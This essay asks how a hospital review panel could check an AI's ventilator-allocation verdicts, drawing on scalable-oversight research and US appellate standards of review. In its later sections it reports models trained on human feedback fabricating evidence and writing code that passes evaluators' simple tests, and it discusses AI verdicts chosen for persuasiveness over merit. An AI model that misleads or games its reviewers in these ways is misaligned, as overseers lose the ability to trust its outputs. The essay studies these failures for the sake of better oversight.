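Sudoku and factoring make the gap between solving and checking look more general than it is, because both belong to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, since a single instruction to print a word will do. But Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

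Defenders of the gap reply that nobody has to accept a program they cannot check. They can ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it stops. The hospital could likewise tell its panel to reject any verdict whose justification the members cannot follow. This would protect patients from some bad advice, and the AI could still offer verdicts the members would not have thought of, but the panel would have to discard any good verdict that was too subtle for them to understand.

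In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai doubts that philosophy has anything like a mathematical proof. In mathematics, a proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after another round or two to repair mistakes. In philosophy, people answer arguments with counterarguments and then reply to those, and there may be no number of rounds that is always enough. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that is allowed to change its answer. The machine may eventually reach the right answer and stop changing it, but an observer can never tell whether the current answer is the last.

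Dai illustrates this in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* with image generators, which used to draw hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Almost anybody could see the mistake at once, so developers could quickly and easily tell whether they were fixing it. Bad philosophy is much harder to recognise, and there is no large set of agreed good examples to train on. Dai later noted that image generators had become much better at drawing hands, which fits this explanation.

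One reader objected that people should be able to notice if an AI is bad at philosophy, and would then be unwilling to give it power. That seems right about gross incompetence, since a panel would spot a justification that contradicts itself. But the panel might not be able to tell a very good justification from an excellent one, and a claim that AI decisions are better than human ones depends on that distinction. Dai also worries about plausible arguments for bad ideas, which would make the panel's checks misleading as well as difficult.

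Carlsmith explains why ethics may be harder to check than other subjects that lack quick feedback. We can't grade a forecast for 2040 yet, but we can grade the same forecaster's predictions for next month once the month is over. In ethics, no later result ever shows whether a verdict was right, which is also why the credentials problem arises.

He also thinks that ethical questions may have no answers independent of how humans reason. In that case, an AI's philosophy would be good if humans would endorse it on reflection. A panel would then be better placed to check it, because its members' considered opinions would be a sample of the judgments that set the standard. But the sample would be small, and six months and one meeting may not allow enough reflection.

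Dai's argument counts most against the claim that the AI's verdict was right, but the hospital can compare two verdicts without settling moral philosophy. A chess player can often see that one move is better than another without knowing the best one. If the committee overlooked the patient coming out of surgery and the AI did not, the panel has a good reason to prefer the AI's reasoning. If the two differ only in how much weight they give to future years, the panel faces the same endless debate that Dai describes.

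### Critics and debates

An omission is hard to find but easy to confirm, so a panel would benefit from someone who points omissions out. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, proposes using AI for this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are not good at finding every bug in a large program, but they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real once a second model points to it.

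OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise computer code in *LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024). On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and found about as many real bugs.

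A debate goes further by giving each side a critic. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they could not read. Each question had two possible answers, and two AI models that had read the story each argued for a different one. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without help. When weaker AI models were the judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

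The debaters had a large advantage because they had seen the story and the judges had not. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When both had the same information, as in mathematics and logic problems, the results were mixed.

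Debate seems to help even when judges have strong opinions. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested judges on disputed COVID-19 claims about which they already held firm beliefs. Judges were more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing one adviser, and even those who initially doubted accurate claims improved a little.

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer and could count how often judges reached it, which nobody can do for the ventilator decision. The hospital can still guess where debate would help, because debate helped most clearly when the debaters knew more than the judge. An AI critic might know about a study of survival after 65, or notice an entry on page 40 of the file that the panel missed. It has no similar advantage on how much a year of life should count, so debating that question may not help the panel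 decide.

### Checking criticisms one at a time

A panel with a list of criticisms still has to decide which are true and which are important. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured how well experts do this for scientific papers. They split reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals into single criticisms. The reviews came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models of late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Then 45 scientists judged whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones and, for those with at least some significance, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

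For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms. The two agreed on correctness 85.8 per cent of the time, on evidence 88.0 per cent, and on significance 59.9 per cent. Scientists seem to agree more about facts than about how much they matter, though part of the gap arises because significance was rated on three levels and the other questions on two. Most criticisms were also rated correct, so two raters would have agreed on correctness about 80 per cent of the time by chance. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was therefore no higher for correctness (0.28) than for significance (0.31). The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted by such lopsided ratings and was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

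The study also gives some idea of how much reviewers overlook. On average, a human reviewer made only 25.8 per cent of the criticisms that another human reviewer had made of the same paper. If each reviewer independently had that chance of noticing any given problem, three reviewers would together miss 41 per cent of the problems, and five would miss 22 per cent. The true proportions missed are probably higher because some problems are harder to notice than others, although not every criticism concerns a real problem.

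AI critics could find some of what people miss. About 26 per cent of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists judged 82 per cent of these correct. GPT-5.2 met the strictest standard (correct, highly significant and well supported) with 60.0 per cent of its criticisms, compared with 48.2 per cent for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. It also made more incorrect criticisms. The researchers limited the models to five criticisms per paper but let human reviewers make any number, so GPT-5.2 may have gained from leaving out its weaker points.

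Each additional AI critic would help less than the first, because two AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as two human reviewers did. This overlap also weakens the plan to trust philosophical conclusions that several AIs agree on, since models with similar training may do so for reasons unrelated to the truth.

The checking also took a long time. The scientists spent 469 hours on 109 sets of ratings, or about 4.3 hours per set. At that pace, a hospital could review a few dozen discordant cases, but probably not every decision an AI makes in a year.

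### Tests that need no answer key

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed a way to find mistakes in answers that no human can grade. If a model gives two answers that can't both be right, at least one is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. They found that a chess engine that plays far better than any human gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions. They also found that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a serious crime to his record.

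The hospital could devise similar checks. If the AI gives the woman the ventilator when her chance of survival is 60 per cent, it should still give it to her if her chance rises to 65 and nothing else changes. If it prefers patient A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Tossing a coin for each pair would break this last rule in a quarter of all groups of three patients, so a rate of 2 or 3 per cent would show that the AI is following some sort of ranking. The hospital could put the same cases to its committee, spread over several weeks so that members don't remember their answers.

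Language models do fail such tests on moral questions. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to act and when asked whether to refrain. A panel that saw only one wording could not notice this inconsistency.

It is less clear what passing a consistency check shows. Paleka and colleagues found in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that models whose predictions were more consistent with one another also tended to be more accurate when checked against what happened. Consistency is therefore some evidence of accuracy in forecasting, but nobody can establish the same link in ethics, because there is no measure of accuracy to compare consistency with. Bentham's Bulldog notes that careful reflection might make beliefs more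 coherent without correcting a wrong starting point.

The checks also rest on moral assumptions. Almost everyone accepts that a better chance of survival should not count against a patient. Fewer would agree that two patients who differ only in age should be treated alike. A few philosophers deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. The hospital should use only the rules that its panel and committee both accept before they see any results, even though this leaves out the most disputed questions.

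Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, has suggested a more ambitious test. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people tend to overlook how advanced AI could extend expert advice to subjects they now treat as matters of subjective judgment, such as philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog describes Shulman's plan for doing this. Developers would train several AIs to form beliefs in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, for instance, and another to simple general principles. Developers would then see which AIs do best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where they can check the answers, and put the philosophical questions to those AIs.

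This could remove some bad habits. An AI that ignores large numbers or is too sure of itself will make poor forecasts, and the same faults would harm its moral reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the plan may be the most promising one available, but concedes that the right way to reason about checkable questions may be wrong for uncheckable ones, and that morality may depend on starting with the right intuitions. A reader who commented on the essay at Forethought is also concerned that the methods may not carry over, and does not see why this plan should get people as close to the right answers as they can get.

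Developers could test part of the assumption by checking whether the methods that work best in mathematics also work best in forecasting. If success does not carry over between these fields, which both have answer keys, it is unlikely to carry over to moral judgment, which has none. *MoReBench* found that models' results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict their moral reasoning scores, although Zhu and Lazar's criticisms make those scores hard to interpret. The plan also cannot choose between two AIs that differ only in their values. If both forecast survival equally well, but only one counts future years of life, they will get the same marks in every checkable field and give the ventilator to different patients.

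## How much benefit of the doubt the panel gives

Checks like these narrow a disagreement, but panel members will still encounter verdicts they would not have chosen but cannot show to be wrong. Whether they approve such a verdict depends on how much benefit of the doubt they give it. Appeal courts face the same problem and have developed rules for it.

In the United States, someone who loses a trial can usually appeal to a higher court. The appeal judges, normally three, read the trial record and the lawyers' arguments but hear no witnesses. They then affirm or reverse the decision, and may also send the case back to the trial judge. The standard of review determines how wrong a decision must be before they overturn it. Some standards require deference, which means letting a decision stand even if the reviewer might have decided differently.

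The hospital gave its panel no such standard. One doctor may have voted for the AI because she would have chosen the woman herself, and another because he thought the committee's choice was indefensible, but their votes count the same.

### From no deference to almost complete deference

*Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (Georgetown Law Writing Center, 2019) places standards of review on a continuum. De novo review is at one end. Appeal judges using it decide the question afresh, and they use it for questions of law, such as what a statute means. In *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991), a nursing student had sued the college that made her leave because of her weight. The appeals court accepted the trial judge's view of Rhode Island contract law partly because he knew that state's law well. The Supreme Court held that the appeals court should have worked out the law for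 itself.

Appeal judges overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, meaning that the whole of the evidence leaves them with a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. In the leading case, *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985), a committee offered the job of city recreation director to a man and turned down the only woman among eight applicants. The trial judge found that she was better qualified and that the committee had rejected her because of her sex. An appeals court read the same evidence and disagreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored the finding because a trial judge who picks either of two views the evidence permits has not clearly erred.

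Zobrosky objects that the *Anderson* rule lets any plausible finding stand, even one that fails to protect someone's constitutional rights as fully as possible. A hospital might share that concern about a finding that a patient had refused treatment, and ask its panel to examine such findings without deference.

The next standard on the continuum, substantial evidence, applies to the formal decisions of government agencies and, in a similar form, to jury verdicts. In *Consolidated Edison v. NLRB* (1938), the Supreme Court defined it as evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support the conclusion. The Court added in *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951) that judges must also consider the evidence on the other side. For less formal agency decisions, judges ask whether the agency's explanation follows from the evidence, and they consider only the reasons the agency gave at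 the time.

Trial judges also make many decisions by weighing several factors without a fixed formula, and appeal judges overturn these only for an abuse of discretion. In *Koon v. United States* (1996), a judge had sentenced two Los Angeles police officers to 30 months in prison for their part in beating Rodney King, although the sentencing guidelines recommended at least 70. The Supreme Court held that the judge could consider King's own conduct and the danger the officers would face in prison, but should not have counted the loss of their careers. It sent the case back for a new sentence.

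An abuse-of-discretion standard would divide the ventilator dispute into two questions. Whether future years of life may count at all resembles a question of law, so the panel would decide it without deference. If they may count, the panel would accept any reasonable weight the decision-maker gave them. Courts show the most deference to decisions they do not review at all, such as a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

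Small differences between standards may matter little in practice. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Supreme Court compared the clear-error standard with the slightly more deferential one used for agencies. The Court could find no case, other than the one before it, in which a reviewing court had conceded that the choice between them would change the result. Peters (2009) also describes judges who mislabel the standards, apply them inconsistently or recite them as boilerplate. Instead of using five grades of deference, a hospital would probably do better to ask its panel two clear questions: what would you have decided, and was this decision within reason?

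### Deference to agencies

Government agencies often have to interpret the laws they enforce, and American courts have changed how much weight they give those interpretations. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on call to answer fire alarms. The Supreme Court held that the responsible agency's view did not bind judges but deserved respect, depending on how thoroughly the agency had considered the matter, how sound its reasoning was, and whether it had been consistent.

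*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) went further. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency had decided to let a whole factory count as one source. The Court set out a two-step test. If Congress had clearly answered the question, judges had to follow its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if they preferred another.

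The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge by herring fishers to a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. Judges must now use their own judgment to find the best reading of a statute, though they may still give an agency's view the respect *Skidmore* described. If a statute gives an agency discretion, judges check that the agency has stayed within the limits of that discretion.

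Suppose the hospital's policy says to give a ventilator to "the patient who will benefit most". That could mean the man, who has the better chance of survival, or the woman, who stands to gain more years. Under a rule like *Chevron*, the panel would have to approve both the AI's choice and the committee's, because both rest on reasonable readings of the policy. Under *Loper Bright*, the panel would decide for itself what the policy meant. Only then would it be comparing the two verdicts, but its own reading would be the standard.

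*Skidmore* offers a compromise in which a decider has to earn weight for its view. The hospital could check whether the AI interpreted the policy the same way in last year's cases or changed its interpretation to suit the result.

### Whether the reasons for deference apply to an AI

Appeal courts defer to trial judges partly because trial judges see and hear the witnesses. Bona Law, a law firm, compares appeal judges to football officials in the replay booth, who don't want to overrule a referee who stood ten feet from the play unless the recording shows a clear mistake. This reason supports deferring to the committee, whose members could visit the ward, but not to an AI that worked from the same patients' file the panel has.

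The comparison could be spoiled if the panel defers to the committee's verdict and not to the AI's, because the committee will then win every close case. The panel can avoid this by deferring to observations instead of verdicts. If a committee member recorded that the man was getting weaker, the panel would accept that as a fact and judge both verdicts in light of it.

*Anderson* gave other reasons for deference that hold even when all the evidence is on paper. Trial judges have experience in finding facts, and repeating their work would take a great deal of effort and probably add little accuracy. One might claim similar experience for an AI that has handled thousands of cases. The argument about repeated work applies to any decider, but the effort needed to check a verdict is not evidence that the verdict is right.

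Courts also defer to agencies because of their expertise. The panel can reasonably defer to the AI's survival estimates if earlier ones have proved accurate. But the panel is supposed to find out whether the AI has moral expertise, so if it deferred to the AI on moral questions, it would be assuming the answer.

Another reason to defer to the first decider is that someone gave it the authority to choose. The hospital gave that authority to its triage committee, while the AI only advises. If the hospital later let the AI allocate ventilators within a set policy, the panel might have to respect the AI's choices as it now respects the committee's. But authority only determines who may choose between two reasonable options, and people with authority often choose badly.

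### Protection for business decisions

Company directors get even more protection than trial judges. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, with adequate information, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Shareholders who sue over a decision that lost money must overcome that presumption before the court will consider whether the decision was wise.

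Courts adopted the rule partly because it is hard to judge a decision fairly in hindsight. In *Joy v. North* (1982), Judge Ralph Winter wrote that a lawsuit years later is a poor way to evaluate a business decision, because directors often have to decide quickly and with incomplete information. He added that shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they benefit when directors take sensible risks. Directors who feared a lawsuit after every loss would take too few of those risks.

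Under the rule, the court focuses on how the directors made the decision rather than on the decision itself. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for well above its market price, but only after a two-hour meeting and without reading the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court denied them the rule's protection because they had not informed themselves.

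A hospital could partly apply this rule to an AI. Logs can show which records the AI retrieved, and auditors can check whether anyone trained it to save the hospital money, which would be something like a conflict of interest. It is harder to say what good faith would mean for an AI. The rule would also make the review nearly useless for testing whether the AI's decisions are better than human ones, because a well-informed AI with bad moral priorities would pass. A hospital that hides the outcome from its panel has already removed much of the hindsight problem, so it has less need for such strong protection.

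### What an affirmance rate measures

The approval rate for the same set of decisions can vary widely with the standard of review. Suppose the panel reviews 100 of the AI's decisions. It would have made 60 of them itself, finds another 30 reasonable although it would have chosen differently, and considers 10 clearly wrong. The panel would affirm 60 per cent under de novo review and 90 per cent under abuse of discretion. It would probably also affirm 90 per cent under clear error, since a reviewer who finds a choice reasonable is unlikely to be convinced that it was a mistake.

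Now suppose the panel reviews the committee's decisions in the same cases.

| Panel's opinion | AI | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Would have decided the same | 60 | 75 |
| Would have decided differently, but finds it reasonable | 30 | 5 |
| Clearly wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Affirmed under de novo review | 60% | 75% |
| Affirmed under abuse of discretion | 90% | 80% |

The AI does better than the committee only when the panel gives the benefit of the doubt. A hospital could get whichever result it wanted by choosing the standard after seeing the votes, so it should fix the standard in advance and publish all three counts.

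A deferential rate measures how often a decider stays within what the panel will tolerate, which is useful for judging whether an AI is safe to consult. It doesn't measure how often the AI chose the better of two tolerable options. The de novo rate measures agreement with the panel, so it penalizes the AI whenever the AI is right and the panel is wrong. A deferential standard avoids that penalty, but it gives the same credit to an AI with better judgment than the panel's as to one whose decisions are merely reasonable.

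### How often appeal courts affirm

Real appeal courts affirm most of what they review. According to U.S. Courts, the federal courts of appeals decided 24,318 cases on the merits in the year to September 2025 and reversed 7.9 per cent of the appeals among them. The rate was 7.5 per cent in criminal cases and 11.5 per cent in private civil cases not involving prisoners. U.S. Courts' *Just the Facts* (2016) reports that under 9 per cent of 2015 appeals ended in reversal.

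Courts did not necessarily approve the other 92 per cent in full. They dismissed some appeals and refused permission for others, and decisions they affirmed in part and reversed in part officially count as affirmed. Among only the appeals that ended as affirmed or reversed, the reversal rate is about 10 per cent.

The reversal rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of trial judges' work. The appeals court for the District of Columbia reversed 86.9 per cent of criminal cases (153 of 176) in the 2025 figures. Two years earlier, U.S. Courts recorded 10 per cent (4 of 40). The most likely explanation is the presidential pardons of January 2025 for people convicted over the attack on the Capitol, many of whom had appeals pending. Without that court's criminal cases, the national reversal rate would have been 7.2 per cent.

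In *The Futility of Appeal* (2005), Guthrie and George call judges' tendency to affirm on appeal the "affirmance effect". They look for explanations in economics, political science and psychology. Economists would look first at which disputes people choose to appeal, and political scientists at judges' policy preferences and the institutions they work in. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer the existing state of affairs (status quo bias) and to feel worse about harm they cause by acting than about the same harm from doing nothing (omission bias). Both biases favour affirming, because it leaves things as they are and makes the result feel like somebody else's doing.

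A high affirmance rate could therefore mean that trial judges seldom make serious mistakes or that appeal judges miss them. It is hard to separate these explanations using court records. *Why Appeals Courts Rarely Reverse Lower Courts* (Barry Edwards, 2019) reports an experiment in which law students and political science majors decided appeals. Edwards randomly varied which side had won in the lower court, and that side was significantly more likely to win the appeal. He estimates that this bias may inflate affirmance rates by as much as 7 per cent. The effect could be smaller or larger among experienced judges.

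This matters to the hospital because its panel knows which verdict the hospital carried out. If the file presents the committee's choice as the decision under review and the AI's as a challenge to it, the committee may gain an unearned advantage. If the review is set up to audit the AI, the AI could gain that advantage instead. The file should present the two proposals side by side, without describing either as a decision already made.

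Tired reviewers may affirm more often too. Huang found in 2011 that a surge of immigration appeals into two federal courts seemed to lower their reversal rates in unrelated civil cases. *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (Howell, 2026) tested the effect of adding judges, using about 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeal courts. Each additional judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the reversal rate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.31 to 1.31. Howell attributes the uncertainty to poor data and regards the question as open.

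### Which cases reach the reviewer

The Supreme Court reverses far more often than the courts of appeals do. According to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*, it has reversed 71.4 per cent of the decisions it has reviewed since 2007, and 74.6 per cent in the term that began in October 2024. This is largely because the Court chooses its own cases and has little reason to take one only to agree with the result. Bloomberg Law's *Fourth Circuit Loses at Supreme Court With Every Ruling Reversed* (2025) reports that the justices overturned every Fourth Circuit decision they reviewed that term. Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026) records that the Fourth Circuit had decided about 2,400 cases on the merits in a year, while the justices issued final decisions in only 68 argued cases from the whole country.

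In the courts of appeals, the losing party decides whether to appeal. Suppose a trial judge makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The losers appeal 40 of the wrong decisions (80 per cent) and 95 of the right ones (10 per cent). If the higher court corrects every mistake that reaches it and makes none of its own, it reverses 40 cases out of 135, or 30 per cent. If appealing then becomes cheaper and the losers appeal 380 of the right decisions (40 per cent), the court reverses the same 40 cases out of 420, or just under 10 per cent, even though the trial judge's error rate is still 5 per cent.

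Selection also complicates comparisons between groups of cases. Theodore Eisenberg and Michael Heise studied 8,038 civil trials in large counties, which led to 549 concluded appeals. Courts reversed 41.5 per cent of the results that defendants appealed and 21.5 per cent of those that plaintiffs appealed, according to the blog Wash Park Prophet (2007). Appeal judges may favour defendants, or defendants may bring stronger appeals. Eisenberg and Heise still treat both explanations as possible in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?* (2015). In *Beware of Numbers* (2002), the federal appeals judge Harry Edwards objected to similar work on federal courts because the official database contains very little about what the parties had argued.

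Decision-makers who know that only some people appeal may change how they decide. Hubert shows in a formal model that a judge who cares enough about avoiding reversal will favour the party with more resources. An AI could learn the same bias if its developers trained it to avoid reversals. Families with lawyers complain more often, so an AI that allocates ventilators could have fewer decisions reversed if it favoured their relatives.

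A review based on complaints is also unfair to the committee, because only its verdicts affect patients. The woman's family can complain that she did not get the ventilator, but nobody complains about AI advice the hospital ignored. A panel that sees only complaints will see a large share of the committee's mistakes and few cases where it rightly rejected the AI's advice.

### Scoring judges by agreement with higher courts

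Hasday's proposal deals with much of this selection problem. He would score robot and human judges at the same level of a court system by how often higher courts agree with them. He would limit the test to decisions that rest on written records, because appeal judges can't check what a trial judge concluded from seeing a witness's hand shake.

The system would have to assign cases to robots and humans at random, so that neither group gets the easier ones. Ideally, the higher court would also review a random sample instead of waiting for appeals. Hasday would exclude cases in which the higher court overturns its own precedent, because the lower judge was right to follow it. He also suggests measuring how often losing parties appeal, since they are more likely to pay for an appeal when the decision looks wrong.

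His example is the US immigration system. When he wrote, about 650 immigration judges conducted the trials, and the 23 judges of the Board of Immigration Appeals decided appeals, usually alone and without a written opinion. About a quarter of the board's decisions went on to a federal court of appeals, which must hear such cases if it has jurisdiction. Robots could join the board, and the federal courts' decisions would be used to score them.

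In a second version, some board members would move up to a new Reviewing Immigration Court, and robots would take their seats. The full court would review a random sample of decisions by the robots and the remaining human members. Hasday thinks an attorney general could set this up without Congress, and that the robots might do better than the humans. In 2005, one federal appeals court noted that it had reversed the board in whole or in part in 40 per cent of recent cases, and board members have had to decide about five cases every working day. He would keep some humans on the board permanently so the comparison could continue.

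The hospital could copy most of this design. It could randomly assign each patient's file to the AI or the committee, have each decide the cases it receives, and send a random sample of the decisions to the panel.

One weakness is that Hasday treats the agreement rate as 100% minus the reversal rate. This is correct only when the higher court gives no deference to the original decision. In the example of the 100 decisions, the panel agreed with the AI in 60 cases but would have reversed it in only 10. The reviewing court should therefore record what it would have decided, whether or not it lets the decision stand.

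The proposal also assumes that higher courts are more accurate. This is plausible because appeal judges sit in groups, have more time for each question and see how different trial judges handled similar ones. But the Supreme Court's decisions would be final even if they were less accurate. Justice Jackson made this point in a 1953 opinion when he wrote that the Court is infallible only because it is final. He also wrote that a reversal does not prove that the higher court has done better justice, and that a court above the Supreme Court would undoubtedly reverse many of its reversals too.

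The makeup of an appeals panel clearly affects how often it reverses trial judges. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024) analysed more than 400,000 federal appeals from 1985 to 2020. In published cases after 2000, panels of three Republican-nominated judges reversed Republican-nominated trial judges about 39 per cent of the time. Panels of three Democratic-nominated judges reversed those trial judges about 9 percentage points more often. The 39 per cent figure is much higher than the national reversal rate, partly because courts are more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse. Courts assign panels more or less at random, so differences between the cases are unlikely to explain the gap.

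Hasday's test can survive a fairly inaccurate higher court. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the lower judge is right with probability *p*, and the higher court is right with probability *h*. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*ph* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*).

Suppose a robot is right 90 per cent of the time, a human 80 per cent, and a higher court only 70 per cent. The court agrees with the robot in 66 per cent of cases and with the human in 62 per cent. The robot still scores higher than the human, although both are more accurate than the court. The gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, so the test needs more cases to detect it. If the court did no better than chance, the gap would disappear.

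The assumption of independent errors is much harder to defend. A robot trained on the higher court's past decisions could learn the court's mistakes along with its sound rulings. If it predicted the court perfectly, it would score 100 per cent despite being right only 70 per cent of the time, while a robot that was always right would score 70 per cent.

Changes to the Board of Immigration Appeals have since made this risk concrete. The American Immigration Lawyers Association reports that the Justice Department cut the board from 28 members to 15. NPR's *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy* (2026) found that President Trump's appointees now fill it, and that in 2025 it sided with the government's lawyers in 97 per cent of publicly posted cases, at least 30 percentage points above the average for the previous 16 years. The posted cases may not be typical. But if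 members of this board moved up to Hasday's reviewing court and voted the same way, a program that always sided with the government, whatever the case file contained, would agree with them 97 per cent of the time.

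## What a persuasive justification does to the panel

A program that can predict which verdicts its reviewers favor can win their approval by giving those verdicts, and one that writes well can also persuade them to approve verdicts they would otherwise reject. Volokh proposes a test for robot judges in which a panel of experts compares written opinions. He doesn't consider the panel's openness to persuasion a flaw, because he thinks a good judge, human or artificial, is one who persuades such a panel.

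### Persuasion as the test

Volokh notes that experts disagree about which legal decisions are fair, wise or correct, and that a single expert may find several answers defensible. But anyone who reads an opinion can say whether it convinced them that the result is right, whatever they take "right" to mean. A panel that cares about compassion can ask which opinions convinced it that the result was compassionate.

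He uses "persuasion" to mean that readers end up agreeing with the result, even if they already agreed with it. Admiring the writing is not enough, since lawyers often praise an argument without accepting it.

He also turns the test into a way of building a judge. The program writes the best opinion it can for every available result, then picks the result whose opinion would persuade most. Let *R* be the set of possible results, *M*(*r*) the most persuasive opinion for result *r*, and *P*(*o*) how persuasive the evaluators would find opinion *o*. The program chooses a result *a* for which

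*P*(*M*(*a*)) ≥ *P*(*M*(*b*)) for every *b* in *R*,

and issues the opinion *M*(*a*). In the ventilator case, *R* contains only the man and the woman. The AI would write the strongest justification for each, estimate which one the panel would find more convincing, and recommend that patient.

Volokh acknowledges that persuasion can be manipulative, citing Cicero's warning about eloquence without wisdom. He answers that the evaluators would be retired judges, who have spent decades listening to trained persuaders and should be good at discarding improper appeals to emotion. If they accept an argument, he asks, what more could anyone reasonably want? It would be odd for a reviewer to say that an AI's opinions keep convincing her but that it is bad at judging.

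Hasday objects that an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. He imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park and a father who brings a baby stroller. A reader strongly believes the father should not get a citation. A very persuasive opinion in favour of the citation persuades her that the case is fairly close, but she still believes the citation would be wrong. A one-line opinion against the citation doesn't change her view at all, but she thinks it is right.

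As it stands, the example does not count against Volokh, because by his definition the long opinion failed to persuade her. It would count against him if the opinion had been slightly better. It would then have persuaded her to endorse a citation for pushing a stroller, and she would not have felt that anything had gone wrong. She might start to suspect a problem if she learned that the same author could have convinced her of the opposite just as easily.

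### A rule that aims at approval

Volokh's rule ranks results only by predicted approval, so a program that follows it well will get high approval whether or not its verdicts are right.

Suppose the panel's score for a justification is the verdict's merit plus a number for how well the verdict lends itself to a moving argument. The right verdict has one point more merit than the wrong one. The second number is unrelated to merit and varies independently for each verdict, along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the program picks the verdict whose justification scores higher, it will be wrong in 24 per cent of cases. Panel members who side with the higher-scoring justification will agree with the program every time, including when it is wrong.

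If reviewers were harder to sway, so that the standard deviation was half a point, the program would be wrong in only 8 per cent of cases. The case for Volokh's criterion therefore depends on how well experts can separate the merits of a verdict from how persuasively it is argued.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared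 with a non-political chat, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence on average, and the AI by about 21.

The experts in these experiments were the persuaders, and their audience was online survey-takers, so the results don't show how a panel of doctors and ethicists would respond. The closest evidence is that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew relatively more about the issue (5.4 points) than among people who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

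The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI averaged 294 words per message, and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (*r* = 0.05).

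The hospital could easily act on this by limiting each justification to 200 words. Unlike the survey-takers, its panel can also read at its own pace and check each claim against the file. The effects faded from 12.9 points right after a conversation with the AI to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but the panel votes the same afternoon, too soon for that fading to help.

### When training rewards approval

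An AI may learn to persuade even if no one intends it to. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Volokh's rule is similar but uses retired judges instead of paid raters.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and then asked people to judge their answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised accuracy. In one of the story experiments, evaluators accepted 41 per cent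 of wrong answers before the training and 65 per cent after. The trained models sometimes made up evidence for wrong answers, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

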